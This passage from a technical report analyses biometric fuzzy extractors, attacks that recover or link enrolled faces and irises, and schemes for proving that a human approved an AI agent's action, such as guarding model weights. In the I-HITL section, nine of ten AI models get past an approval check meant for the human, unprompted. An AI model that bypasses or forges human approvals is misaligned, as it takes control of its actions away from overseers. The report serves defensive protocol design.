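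It can also be difficult to decide what counts as a stored record. *From Classification to Consistent Templates* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes another scheme that stores hashes and no sketch. The scheme trains several neural networks to recognise the enrolled people, gives each person a different label in each network, and hashes the combined labels. On one set of face videos, it accepted 98.6 per cent of genuine attempts and had a false match rate of about 1 in 1.8 million. However, the impostors were other enrolled people, whom the networks had already learned to tell apart.

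Song and colleagues analyse the scheme under the full disclosure model, but they claim security only for the stored hashes. They treat weaknesses in the networks as a separate matter. A thief who took everything would also have the networks, which were trained on the enrolled people's faces. Stragapede and colleagues found no thorough analysis of what such networks reveal, and ruled out neural-network methods for their own system.

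An attacker can also recover a template without stealing a record. Rahimi and colleagues show that a live system's accept-or-reject decisions alone can eventually reveal the template almost exactly, however well the system protects it in storage. The attacker has to bypass the camera and submit made-up readings many times, so limiting failed attempts is an effective defence wherever the system can enforce the limit. At NIST's maximum false match rate, the first acceptance alone would take about 10,000 attempts on average, a hundred times the number of consecutive failures that NIST allows.

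## Enrolling one person several times, and altered sketches

An approver may have the same face or irises enrolled many times. Suppose somebody works for three AI companies, each company keeps separate records at two sites, and each site re-enrols its approvers once, after a leak or a change of sensor. That makes 12 records, not counting any held by banks or border agencies. Unlike passwords, which a person can change for each employer, these records all come from the same features.

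One weak record can undermine all of a person's others. Anyone who recovers the reading behind it can try that reading on the other records, because they came from similar readings and a fuzzy extractor needs only a close match. Suppose an approver's gym used Facial-FE, the lattice scheme whose records Prabhakar and colleagues turned back into faces. A thief who stole the gym's record could try the reconstructed face on a much more secure record at an AI company.

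Several records can also reveal too much together, even if each is safe alone. A helper string that reveals 100 of a reading's 1,000 bits can still protect the key. But if each enrolment revealed a different 100 bits, ten records would reveal almost the whole reading. Boyen (2004), in *Reusable Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, showed that the existing definitions allowed this kind of failure, and proposed two stricter ones. In the outsider model, the attacker sees the helper strings from many enrolments. In the insider model, the attacker also gets keys from other enrolments, as a dishonest former employer might. In both models, the attacker chooses how the readings differ.

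Boyen also found that the code-offset construction withstands outsiders if it uses a linear code. The Hamming example shows why. Suppose an approver enrols at one company with the reading 1011001 and at another with 1011011. The syndromes are 100 and 111, which differ by 011, the syndrome of an error in the sixth bit. A thief who steals both syndromes learns which bit changed, but 16 readings are still possible, as many as with one syndrome.

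This depends on both companies using the same code. If the second one rearranges the positions of the Hamming code, its sketch discloses other parities. For some arrangements, two sketches of the same reading narrow the 128 possibilities to 2. Dodis and Smith's method chooses a random code for each enrolment. This hides properties of the reading in a single record, but it makes several records together reveal more than they would if they shared a code. Using one code everywhere also has a possible drawback. Wang and colleagues modelled a person enrolled at several devices, some of which an attacker has compromised. They found that the choice of codes that leaks least about the body can make it easier to use the stolen data to get into the remaining devices.

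### Recognising two records of the same person

Even when two records don't reveal the reading, they may reveal that they belong to the same person. Simoens, Tuyls and Preneel showed this in 2009 for code-offset sketches. As Lacharme (2023), in *Nonlinear Fuzzy Commitments with Kerdock Codes*, explains, the reason is that XORing two sketches gives

s₁ ⊕ s₂ = (w₁ ⊕ w₂) ⊕ (c₁ ⊕ c₂)

With a linear code, c₁ ⊕ c₂ is another codeword, so if the two readings are within the tolerance of each other, the result is within the tolerance of a codeword. If the result isn't that close to any codeword, the readings are too far apart to match.

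Lacharme points out that only a negative answer is certain, since unrelated readings could give a result near a codeword by chance. How often this happens depends on the code. The comparison is useless with the 7-bit Hamming code, because every 7-bit string is within one bit of a codeword. But with the 511-bit code that Juels and Wattenberg proposed for fingerprints, fewer than one random string in 10^32 lies within 85 bits of a codeword, so a positive answer would be almost conclusive unless strangers' readings are often alike. The comparison also works about as often as an ordinary login, because both need two readings of the same person to fall within the tolerance. Raising the tolerance to make login easier for approvers therefore also makes their records easier to link.

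Lacharme proposes nonlinear codes, in which the sum of two codewords usually isn't a codeword. In one Kerdock code, a nonlinear code with a fast decoder, about 91 per cent of such sums lie 16 bits from the nearest codeword, too far for the code, which corrects only 13 errors. This prevents the comparison in most cases but brings back the other problem, because a second sketch of the same reading can rule out more candidates than the first, which can't happen with a linear code. Boyen proved that sketches based on such nonlinear codes are not safe to reuse.

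*On the (Non-)Reusability of Fuzzy Sketches and Extractors* (Blanton and Aliasgari, 2011) extended the analysis to the fuzzy vault, which hides a finger's ridge points among decoys. In the paper's settings, a finger has 38 genuine points out of 63,001 possible positions, the vault stores about 300 points, and a match requires 18 shared genuine points. Two vaults of the same finger therefore have at least 18 points in common, while two random sets of 300 would share one or two. The paper found that an attacker had a significant advantage in telling whether two vaults came from the same finger, even in the hardest case, where unrelated fingers shared 17 genuine points. It also cites an experiment in which Kholmatov and Yanikoglu unlocked 118 of 200 pairs of vaults known to be related.

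The improved vault of Dodis and colleagues has no decoys but also no randomness, so the same reading always produces the same sketch. Researchers later found a way to link its records even when the readings differ.

### IronMask: three records instead of ten million

Prabhakar and colleagues estimated that a thief would need about ten million records to recover a face from the scheme that draws a new random lattice at each enrolment, whereas three records are enough to recover one from IronMask, another face scheme.

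IronMask, by Kim and colleagues, protects face readings produced by ArcFace, software that represents each face as 512 numbers and compares faces by angle. Each reading is a point on a hypersphere, the equivalent of a sphere's surface in 512 dimensions. The codewords are points on the hypersphere with exactly 16 non-zero coordinates, each 1/4 or −1/4. At enrolment, the system picks a random codeword and stores its hash, along with a random rotation that moves the reading onto the codeword. The same rotation moves a later reading of the same face close to the codeword, and the system recovers the codeword by finding the 16 coordinates furthest from zero.

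There are about 2^115 codewords, and the designers claimed at least 115 bits of security against known attacks. That figure measures how hard it is to guess a codeword rather than a face. They also reported a true accept rate of 99.79 per cent at a false match rate of 0.0005 per cent. This is very accurate, but one stranger in 200,000 can still open a given record, so the fuzzy min-entropy is at most 17.6 bits.

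Zhu and Wang (2025) showed in *Hypersphere Secure Sketch Revisited* that the codewords become a weakness when a person enrols more than once. Wherever a codeword has a zero, the stored rotation gives a direction at right angles to the reading, and 496 of the 512 coordinates are zero. The thief doesn't know which ones, but a guess that any given coordinate is zero is right 97 per cent of the time. With one record, every codeword leads to a possible reading, so the thief can't tell which guesses are correct. A second record of the same face rules out nearly all the wrong readings.

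Two records are the minimum. If the two enrolled readings were identical, the attack would take one laptop about 1.7 years on average. A third record cuts this to days, although the time rises steeply as the readings become less alike:

| Angle between enrolled readings | Expected time with three records |
|---|---|
| 0° | 4.8 days |
| 14° | 19 days |
| 26° | 193 days |
| 30° | 1.9 years |
| 36° | 49 years |
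| 43° | 4,800 years |

On real photographs, the expected time was 104 days for three similar poses from FEI, a Brazilian collection of 200 people, and 1.5 years for more varied poses. It was 35.6 years for Color-FERET, where the heads were turned further. Workplace enrolment photographs are usually frontal, so the time for an approver's records would probably be closer to the lower figures. The computation is easy to split among machines, and a thousand laptops would finish the 35.6-year computation in about 13 days.

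Zhu and Wang do not report what share of faces they recovered. They calculated the expected attack times from the chance that a set of guesses was correct, the speed of each attempt and how often a correct set led to the right face. The longer times are projections, because nobody ran those attacks to the end.

One suggested defence is to add random noise to the reading before enrolling it. This hinders a thief more than the approver, because the thief has to reconcile several noisy records, while the approver compares a clean reading with only one. But tolerating the extra noise requires codewords with only 5 non-zero coordinates, and there are about 2^43 such codewords. The other suggested defence is to hide the real rotation among about 86,000 random ones.

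Together, the defences would give about 59 bits of security against exhaustive search on FEI, with a true accept rate of 95 per cent. Each login would take about three seconds, and each record would take up about 84 gigabytes. That would be practical for a company with ten approvers, but not for a consumer service. The security estimate is harder to rely on, because it assumes that nobody will find a better kind of attack, and such an attack disproved the 115-bit claim.

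### Making records safe to reuse

Zhu and Wang say that their attack doesn't affect sample-then-lock or sketches based on linear codes. Sample-then-lock stores several copies of a key, each in a "locker" that opens with a small sample of the reading's bits. It was the first reusable fuzzy extractor to make no assumption about how a person's readings are related. Collecting lockers from several employers doesn't help a thief, provided that the lockers are secure and samples of every enrolled reading are hard to guess. But if each employer drew its own random samples, more enrolments would mean more samples, and the weakest of them would probably be easier to guess. Employers could avoid this by all sampling the same bit positions, as FiveEyes does for all its users.

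Reusable extractors mostly rely on computational assumptions of this kind because security against attackers with unlimited computing power needs too much entropy. According to *Revisiting Post-quantum Robustly Reusable Fuzzy Extractors* (Panja and Safavi-Naini, 2026), a robust and reusable extractor with that level of security needs entropy proportional to the key length multiplied by the number of enrolments. For 12 enrolments and 128-bit keys, that is on the order of 1,500 bits, whereas the paper puts the entropy of an iris at about 249 bits. *Pseudoentropic Isometries* (2018) takes a different approach and transforms the reading before the extractor uses it. But Cachet and colleagues point out that this method only works if each position in the reading has an enormous number of possible values, which rules out strings of bits such as iris codes.

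Blanton and Aliasgari's solution is to give each person a single short secret key, which they reuse whenever they use their biometrics. The system masks each sketch with a fresh pseudorandom string computed from that key, so the records look unrelated to anyone without it. The person never shares the key with a company, as they would a password. Blanton and Aliasgari prove that this protects any existing sketch, even if the attacker chooses the noise between enrolments. But if somebody steals the key, the masks no longer protect any of that person's sketches.

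*Closing the Performance Gap in Biometric Cryptosystems* adopts a remedy for vaults from earlier work that requires no secret. The system renumbers the features in each record using a public permutation specific to that record, so two vaults of the same face no longer overlap in a recognisable way. It applies the same permutation to later readings, so the number of shared features does not change, and neither does the accuracy.

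The 2025 paper's own contribution is to fix the number of features per reading, because variation in that number makes the vault less accurate. In one example, a stranger's reading has 264 features and shares 159 with the vault, which is just enough to open it. With the number fixed at 256, the same proportion would be 154, two short of the 156 needed. Fixing the number recovers most of the accuracy lost by using the vault. But an attacker can still easily open the improved face vaults by trying other people's readings.

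That weakness limits the value of unlinkability. The permutation stops a thief from comparing two vaults directly, but not from trying the same face on both. If a photograph of a named approver opens each vault, the thief knows that both belong to that person. The same attack works on any fuzzy extractor that lets a thief check whether a key is right. Unlinkable records can therefore protect an approver only from people who lack a good enough image of them.

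Cancelable transformations scramble each reading with a token, a value specific to the person, and the system compares readings only in scrambled form. After a leak, the organisation issues a new token. *Cryptanalysis of Cancelable Biometrics Vault* (Lacharme and Thiry-Atighehchi, 2025) explains that analysts usually assume the thief also has the token, and that many of the schemes are insecure under that assumption. Attackers can approximately invert several schemes that multiply the reading by a random matrix. Iris and face schemes that use Bloom filters, a compact way of recording which features are present, don't prevent attackers from linking records of the same person.

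Linkability can endanger the key as well as privacy. Lacharme and Thiry-Atighehchi showed this by attacking the Cancelable Biometrics Vault, a scheme by Ouda, Nandakumar and Ross. The vault stores one scrambled template for each bit of a key, made from either the person's real iris or a fake one, depending on the bit. Scrambled versions of the same iris are recognisably related, which sharply reduces the number of possible keys, so a thief can recover the key from a single vault.

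### When an attacker changes the sketch

So far, the attacker has only read the stored data. An attacker who can also write to it, such as an administrator or an intruder on the network, might change the helper string before the approver uses it. The basic definition of a fuzzy extractor doesn't cover this attack.

In the Hamming example, the enrolled reading is 1011001 and the sketch is 0101001. Suppose an attacker flips the sketch's last bit, making it 0101000. Even if the approver's new reading matches the enrolled one exactly, XORing it with the altered sketch gives 1110001, which the decoder corrects to 1110000. The recovered reading is then 1011000, which is wrong in the last bit, so the system computes the wrong key without detecting the error.

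At the least, this locks the approver out. *Secure Remote Authentication Using Biometrics* (Boyen, Dodis and colleagues, 2005) warns that with some constructions, using an altered helper string could also expose information about the reading. The attacker may also know the wrong key that the approver derives. An approver who logs in remotely could then set up an encrypted connection with an impostor, believing it to be the company's server. Boyen's 2004 scheme let servers authenticate users but didn't prevent this impersonation.

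A robust fuzzy extractor detects such changes. In Boyen and colleagues' definition, the attacker sees the genuine helper string and submits altered versions, which the system tries with the person's later readings. The extractor is robust if the chance that the system accepts any altered version is at most a small ε, for any later readings within the tolerance. The errors may depend on the reading itself, which is realistic because some features are harder to capture than others.

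Their basic construction also stores a hash of the enrolled reading and the sketch together. During recovery, the system recomputes the hash from the recovered reading and the sketch it received, and stops if the result doesn't match. In the example, both the reading and the sketch would have changed, so an attacker would have to supply a matching hash, which requires knowing what reading the system will recover.

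The security proof treats the hash as a perfectly random function. If the hash is long enough, the attacker's chance of success is at most

(4q + 2aV) / 2^m̃

where q is the number of hashes the attacker computes, a is the number of altered strings submitted, V is the number of strings within the tolerance of a reading, and m̃ is the min-entropy left after the sketch. For the 511-bit fingerprint code, V is about 2^327 and m̃ is at most 76. The bound is then far above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing, though this doesn't mean that an attack exists. A second construction, for remote login only, avoids the idealised hash and needs roughly 128 fewer bits of entropy.

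Robustness protects against forged strings, but if a company holds two genuine records of an approver, an attacker could swap them and the hash in each would still be correct. The company would need another way to check which record belongs to which system.

Combining robustness with reusability has proved difficult. Panja and Safavi-Naini broke three published schemes that claimed both, two from 2021 and one from 2023. In each case, an attacker who had seen one or two genuine helper strings could make an altered one that passed the check and produced a different key. The schemes combined values by XOR, so a change to the helper string had a predictable effect on the hidden value used in the check. The attacker could then adjust the check to match.

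The replacement uses an authentication code that remains secure even if an attacker shifts its key. For λ-bit security, it needs about 8λ bits of entropy, plus the entropy lost through the sketch. This is far less than the 258λ of the 2023 scheme it improves on, but at λ = 128 it is still more than 1,000 bits, about four times the paper's figure for an iris.

### Upgrading any fuzzy extractor

Cachet and colleagues compared ten earlier constructions and found that none was reusable, robust and private all at once. They therefore asked whether a general method could add each property to an existing fuzzy extractor, so that any improvement in the basic design would carry over to the extended one.

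For privacy, the answer is yes in principle, though not yet in practice. Like Wichs and Zirdelis's method, theirs obfuscates the recovery program, but it omits a hash whose length the designer had to match to the entropy of the readings. It therefore works with less entropy, and one construction suits a wider range of readings.

Their robustness upgrade attaches a zero-knowledge proof. In effect, the proof shows that whoever made the helper string knew the reading and followed the procedure, and it reveals nothing else. The upgrade preserves privacy, which earlier upgrades did not address. It also needs fewer assumptions than the closest previous method, though everyone must trust a public random string that is independent of the readings.

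The upgrade requires the original extractor to correct twice as many errors as the finished system will tolerate. For the 511-bit fingerprint reading, that would mean 170 errors instead of 85. A 511-bit code that corrects 170 errors has at most two codewords, so a sketch could keep at most one bit of the reading secret. The upgrade is therefore realistic only for much less noisy readings.

A private fuzzy extractor leaks no yes-or-no fact about the reading, but Cachet and colleagues prove that none can stay secure with every kind of side information that leaves the reading hard to guess. Their proof assumes that the obfuscation they use and collision-resistant hash functions exist. The result rules out the natural way to prove that repeated use is safe, which would be to treat a person's other records as side information. The difficulty is that side information can include programs designed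 to work against the extractor, which might be useless alone but revealing when someone runs them on the helper string.

An approver's record at another company is not such a program, so the result rules out a method of proof but does not show that reusable private extractors are impossible. Cachet and colleagues tried and failed to extend it to side information consisting only of other enrolments. Whether a general upgrade for reusability exists remains an open question.

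## Proving that the right person approved this action

A fuzzy extractor that was reusable, robust and private would still show only that somebody supplied a reading close to the approver's. An approval is good evidence only if four separate claims are true:

- Match: the reading is close enough to the one the approver enrolled.
- Liveness: a living person gave the reading to the sensor at that moment.
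- Consent: that person saw this exact action and accepted it.
- Exclusivity: nobody else can reuse the approval or the key that made it.

In each of the situations below, an approval system could receive a valid signature made with the approver's derived key.

| Situation | Match | Liveness | Consent | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody uses a copied photograph | Yes, if it is good enough | No | No | No |
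| An attacker controls the approver's laptop | Yes | Yes | Only if the laptop shows the real action | No, if the attacker keeps the reading or the key |
| Somebody coerces the approver | Yes | Yes | The approver saw the action but did not freely accept it | Yes, until the next threat |
| The approver gives the key to an assistant or an AI agent | Nobody takes a reading | No | No | No |

A derived key is direct evidence only of a match, and the usual false match rate understates how often a chosen impostor would pass. Someone who wants to impersonate a known approver can look for an accomplice who resembles the approver. In a test by the US Department of Homeland Security, the median face system wrongly matched demographically similar people about 11 times as often as random strangers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.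 At that ratio, a system that accepts one random stranger in 10,000 would accept about one demographically similar person in 900.

### Fakes in front of the camera

A liveness check looks for signs that the camera is seeing a photograph, a screen or a mask. Active checks require the person to do something, such as blink or turn their head, while passive checks analyse pictures the system has already taken.

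Liveness detection products vary greatly in how well they stop attacks. In one Homeland Security test, described in Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, one product had an error rate of 88 per cent on attacks with screens and printouts. The median was 2 per cent, and four products stopped every attack. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes a similar spread in the department's next round of tests. The best of the 18 products in that round let no attacks through, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

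A perfect score covers only the kinds of fake the testers tried. *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) showed in the laboratory that a new physical fake could fool open-source face matchers and liveness detectors at the same time. However, the experiments used faces on screens instead of living people and did not test depth-sensing hardware.

Official targets for liveness are also much looser than those for matching. NIST recommends that fewer than 7 per cent of attacks with fakes succeed in tests, which is 700 times its limit for strangers who use their own faces. It allows ten consecutive failures before the system must impose a delay. If attempts were independent, a fake that worked 7 per cent of the time would have about an even chance of succeeding within ten tries. But attempts with the same fake probably aren't independent, since a check that detects it once will tend to detect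 it again.

Liveness checks can also reject the real approver. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive checks on 634 volunteers, using three models of phone. The vendors had set their products to reject about 1 per cent of genuine people. In office light, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine rejected fewer than 3 per cent on every phone. Only four stayed below 3 per cent when an app took the pictures automatically, and only one did in very low light. One product that rejected almost nobody in office light rejected 66 per cent of people in low light on one of the phones. An AI company could avoid most of these false rejections by giving its few approvers a well-lit room and a fixed camera.

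### Readings that never came from a camera

*Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes injection attacks, in which software poses as a camera and supplies prepared or altered video. An attacker who controls the approver's laptop may be able to do this without putting anything in front of the camera, so a check designed to spot paper, screens and masks may find nothing wrong.

The defence is to establish which sensor produced the reading. NIST recommends checking the integrity of the sensor and the device it is attached to, for example by authenticating the sensor or examining signed data about it. If a server does the comparison, it must authenticate the sensor or device before it takes the reading, and the reading must travel over a protected connection.

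Independent testing for injection is still new. European trust service providers, which issue legally recognised electronic signatures and certificates, have until the end of 2026 to test for fakes, injected readings and matching errors (Singal, 2026, *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*). A certification body has added injection detection to its criteria (Biometric Update, *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*), and Homeland Security is extending its tests to deepfakes (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). One product blocked every injection attempt in a laboratory evaluation (Burt, 2026, *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*), but few face-recognition providers have confirmed that they meet the relevant standard.

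A fuzzy extractor accepts any close reading from any source. A company that relied on the derived keys would therefore need separate evidence that a trustworthy sensor took the reading and that the liveness check passed.

### Presence is not a decision

Even a genuine reading from a living approver does not show that the approver decided to approve the action. NIST points out that a phone's front camera may capture the user's face while they are doing something else. NIST's guidelines therefore also require a deliberate act, such as pressing a button, where a biometric could work without the person's knowledge. Keys derived from faces carry the same risk, because a laptop could compute one while the approver was reading email.

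The guidelines also require a fresh comparison for every authentication. One of their reasons for restricting biometrics is that biometric matching is probabilistic, while checking a key or password gives a definite answer. With a fuzzy extractor, it is still uncertain whether a given reading will produce the right key, even though checking the key gives a definite answer. NIST acknowledges that template protection, the family of methods that includes fuzzy extractors, can make biometrics revocable, but says that few such systems are available.

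### BIND: a face that authorises an agent's task

BIND, by Benjamin and colleagues, tries to link the reading to a particular decision. It uses fuzzy commitment to attach a person's face reading to one AI agent and one set of permissions, called its scope. If b̃ is the new face reading, the scheme computes

A = Encode(E_T(agent ID ‖ scope))

S = b̃ ⊕ A

token = S ‖ E_I(user ID) ‖ H

Here ‖ joins strings, and Encode applies an error-correcting code. E_T encrypts data so that only the token provider can read it, and E_I encrypts data so that only the identity provider can. H is a hash of the encrypted agent ID and scope.

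Before the user makes the token, the agent determines which permissions the task needs and presents both the permissions and its ID. Before the agent can act, the identity provider decodes b ⊕ S, where b is the user's stored template, and checks the result against H. It logs the user and the hash, then sends the encrypted ID and permissions to the token provider. The token provider decrypts and logs them, then issues the credentials the agent needs to act. Unlike an ordinary fuzzy commitment, BIND masks the new reading and stores the enrolled one.

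The table gives the true accept rates for the face model that produced the headline result. With these settings, the model produced false matches only on LFW-a with 1,024-bit messages, at a rate of 0.12 per cent.

| Photographs | 1,024-bit message | 2,048-bit message | 4,096-bit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFP-FF, frontal faces | 96.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| LFW-a, varied poses and lighting | 93.3% | 88.4% | 84.3% |
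| Multi-PIE, controlled changes of pose, expression and lighting | 89.2% | 88.4% | 75.5% |

The message length determines how much data about the agent and its task the token can carry, not how strongly the token is protected. On LFW-a, the false match rate limits the strength of the 1,024-bit version to about 9.7 bits.

Long strings don't make BIND strong. For a 1,024-bit message, the code produces 3,072 bits, so the reading must be the same length. The face software supplies only 512 numbers, and BIND stretches them to that length using random combinations, which add no information about the face.

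It also adds the same personal random vector to all of a user's readings, because the code can correct errors in only about 14 per cent of the bits, and two pictures of one face would otherwise often differ in more. But this also makes readings of different people more alike. Suppose unrelated faces score 0 on the software's similarity scale, identical pictures score 1, and the system should accept anything above 0.3. The formulas then imply that readings at the threshold differ in 14 per cent of bits, and readings of unrelated faces in only about 17 per cent. This assumes that the impostor has the user's random vector, an assumption Benjamin and colleagues also make in their tests.

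The unencrypted template weakens BIND's claim to provide proof that a user can't later deny. Unlike the public key that checks a digital signature, the template that checks a BIND token can be used to make another token, because it is close enough to the user's reading. A token therefore can't prove to an outside investigator that it came from the user rather than from the identity provider or someone who stole the provider's database. Each approval also leaves an agent with another masked reading of the same face, and the deferred security analysis would have to cover the effect of accumulating these readings.

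BIND ties a successful approval to a scope, which a derived key alone would not do. The scope can also include a time limit or a one-time value to prevent reuse. But the agent proposes the scope, and the scheme doesn't specify how to show it to the user. On a compromised laptop, the user might read one scope and authorise another.

### Approving one exact action

Other proposals from 2026 focus on the action itself. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly what the system then does. European payment rules already apply the second condition to remote payments. The approval code must depend on the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code.

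Their own design places a gateway between the agent and the systems it tries to use. The gateway turns the requested action into a precise description, stores it and builds the approval screen from it. A passkey on the user's phone signs a value computed from the description, and the gateway carries out only the stored action, and only once. For a model release, the description would have to identify the exact weights file and destination, because "Approve release" would not be specific enough.

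The wording on the screen can matter as much as the cryptography. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30 per cent of attacks when given the agent's own description of the action, and 98 per cent when given a screen built from the actual action. With that screen, they also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study tested no people. In a simulation of a human approver, flooding the approver with requests still succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time, so an exact description is little help to an approver who has stopped reading.

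*Agent Authenticator* takes a similar approach to high-risk actions. The approver's device receives a summary of the action, and the passkey signs a hash of the action, a single-use number from the service and a counter. The signature therefore can't authorise a different action or the same one twice. The proposal has no full implementation yet. *Provable Authority*, a company white paper by Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), describes biometric approval of one exact payment, followed by a single-use credential.

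Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that a passkey signs the value it receives without displaying what that value represents, so the approver has to trust the screen to show the action accurately.

### What it takes when the agent controls the computer

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) examines how a service can get a genuine approval when an AI agent controls the approver's computer. In its experiments, nine of ten AI models got past an approval check meant for the human user at least once without being prompted to.

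A protocol must have two properties, completeness and approval binding. Completeness means that the service accepts an honest person's approval. Approval binding means that the service accepts an approval of an action only if the person saw a request for that action and approved it, whatever the compromised computer did. Completeness is necessary because a service that rejected every approval would have approval binding but be useless.

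They prove that no protocol can have both properties if all communication between the person and the service passes through the compromised computer. The computer can read everything the person receives and controls everything the service receives. It can therefore work out what the person would have sent to approve an action, and send that itself. The proof does not model biometrics, but taking a biometric reading on the same computer does not obviously solve the problem, because the computer can copy the reading.

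A trusted entity outside the agent's control, such as a separate device, is therefore necessary. It is not sufficient, because the agent might still be able to impersonate the device or the person using it. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that approval binding is possible exactly when both of these connections are protected:

- Between the person and the device, either the device can show the person something the agent can't read, or the person can send the device something the agent can't forge.
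- Between the device and the service, either the service can send the device something the agent can't read, or the device can send the service something the agent can't forge.

A device with a button and a screen that the agent can't alter meets the condition for the person. But without a protected connection to the service, the agent could register its own key and claim that it came from the device. Services usually prevent this with attestation, which is signed evidence from the device about how it made the key and protects it. The service checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key before registering the approver's key.

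Breckenridge and colleagues also consider an approver who wants to hand approvals over to an agent. If the approver can copy the key out of the device, attestation proves only where the key was made, not who has it now. They call a protocol strong if it resists this kind of delegation, and weak if it works only with an honest approver. Their classification of common methods includes the following:

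| Method | Trusted screen | Attested key | Key stays in the device | Approval binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| The same wallet, with a key made from the owner's recovery phrase | Yes | Yes | No | Weak |
| Countersign phone app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Standard FIDO2 security key | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| App that asks the user to approve a login | Yes | No | Yes | None |
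| One-time code by text message or email | No | No | No | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI both use security keys, but pressing a key's button proves only that someone approved an action, not who approved it or which action they meant to approve. The key has no screen, so a compromised laptop can show a harmless action while sending the key a dangerous one to sign.

### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype, Countersign, to show that an ordinary phone can act as the trusted device. At enrolment, the phone creates a signing key in its secure hardware. It sends the service the public key, with evidence signed by Google or Apple that the key is in that hardware and that the app is genuine. To approve an action, the person reads it in the app and uses the phone's biometric sensor, and the phone then signs the action. The core of the system is about 800 lines of code on the server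 and 150 in each of the Android and iPhone apps.

The biometric has a practical advantage over an on-screen button because software that controls a phone's screen can simulate a tap, whereas the sensor sends its reading directly to secure hardware. But that hardware can't check what was on the screen, so linking the person's gesture to the displayed action still depends on the app and the operating system. Android used to have a feature that displayed and signed a message inside protected hardware, but Google withdrew it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain.

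The guarantee is weaker on iPhones. Apple's evidence does not show whether somebody has disabled the operating system's protections. On Android, the hardware enforces the rule that every signature needs a fresh biometric check and includes that rule in its evidence. On an iPhone, the service has to rely on the app's claim that this rule was followed.

Attestation also describes the phone at a particular moment. Countersign gets new evidence from Google at each approval, but this would still miss an attack on the operating system after the phone last started. On an iPhone, attestation could miss any attack after enrolment. The prototype also has no way to recover a lost key. The analysis assumes that the service is honest and carries out exactly the approved action, so an AI company would need separate protection for the server that releases the weights.

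### Keys that an approver can hand over

An approver might give an assistant a security key and its PIN before going on holiday, or give an AI agent access to a passkey to save time. Some passkeys make this easy because a cloud service copies their private keys between a person's devices. NIST classes these keys as exportable and doesn't allow them at its highest assurance level, which requires keys to be kept in hardware that stops software from copying them.

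Keys derived from biometrics do poorly by the criteria of Breckenridge and colleagues, who do not classify such keys themselves. If ordinary software on a laptop computes the key, the service has no attestation and can't tell who holds the key. A fuzzy extractor also produces the same key each time, so an attacker who controls the laptop during one approval can keep the key and sign later actions. A fresh random number in each request stops an attacker from reusing an old signature, but not from making a new one with a stolen key.

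Computing the key inside attested hardware would protect it there, but the approver could still reproduce it elsewhere from the same face and the helper string. That would give at most the weak form of approval binding. The hardware could keep the helper string secret, but the scheme would then depend on a secret stored in a device, which fuzzy extractors are supposed to avoid. A random key that never leaves the hardware would resist delegation better.

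Even the strong form doesn't guarantee careful oversight, because an approver can accept every request without reading it, or conceivably build a machine to press the button. But it does rule out the excuse that an agent took over the approver's key. If the evidence is sound, a person used the device to approve that action.

### Establishing which person approved

Breckenridge and colleagues deliberately do not model which person approved an action. Their model has one human and one trusted device, so the link between them is fixed from the start. A company with several approvers must know whose device it has registered, which the team treats as part of the setup. The company could register the device during a session it authenticated before the agent gained control, or the device could collect biometric information and share it with the company.

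Correct registration doesn't stop an approver from later giving the device to a colleague. Breckenridge and colleagues write that only biometric authentication on every approval would prevent this. Countersign already asks for a biometric each time, but the phone accepts any face or fingerprint enrolled on it. If the approver adds an assistant's fingerprint, the assistant may be able to approve actions too, unless the system invalidates the key when the enrolled fingerprints change.

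A key derived from the approver's iris could help here. The company could register its public key in a supervised session, then require a signature from the derived key as well as one from the phone's hardware key. An assistant's fingerprint would unlock the hardware key but not produce the derived one. The company could get much the same benefit by comparing the approver's face with a template on its own server, if it were willing to store one. Either way, it would need a trusted sensor, and an approver determined to cheat could still give the assistant the derived key along with the phone.

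Biometrics do not detect coercion, because a coerced approver is the right person, is alive, sees the real action and presses the button. Kodathala and colleagues and *Agent Authenticator* both treat people who knowingly approve harmful actions as out of scope. A face or finger may even be easier to obtain by force than a PIN, which the victim has to reveal. Requiring several people to approve (a quorum) makes coercion harder, particularly if they work in different places and each can refuse without the others knowing.

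## Whether a derived key could guard model weights or training runs

Several published security plans for model weights require more than one person to approve sensitive access, but none appears to call for a key derived from an approver's biometrics. The plans still indicate how strong such a key would need to be, what it would protect and where a company could use it.

### What the published plans require

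In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, after interviewing about 30 experts. Each level lists measures that should stop a more capable class of attacker. The measures most relevant to approvals start at SL2:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures for keys and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keys to the stored weights require authentication, and staff use hardware security keys |
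| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy, and at most 20 people can make copies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Keys have at least 128 bits of entropy, and the key to the weights never leaves protected hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody can recover a lost key, and nobody works on the system alone |

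RAND's example for SL2 is a decryption key generated from a password or an authentication device, which protects the weights even if an attacker bypasses the access-control software. A key derived from an iris could serve the same purpose. At SL4, however, protected hardware generates the key to the weights and keeps it inside, so a key that an approver can recompute from an iris doesn't fit the design. The iris-derived key could still help to authorise the hardware to act.

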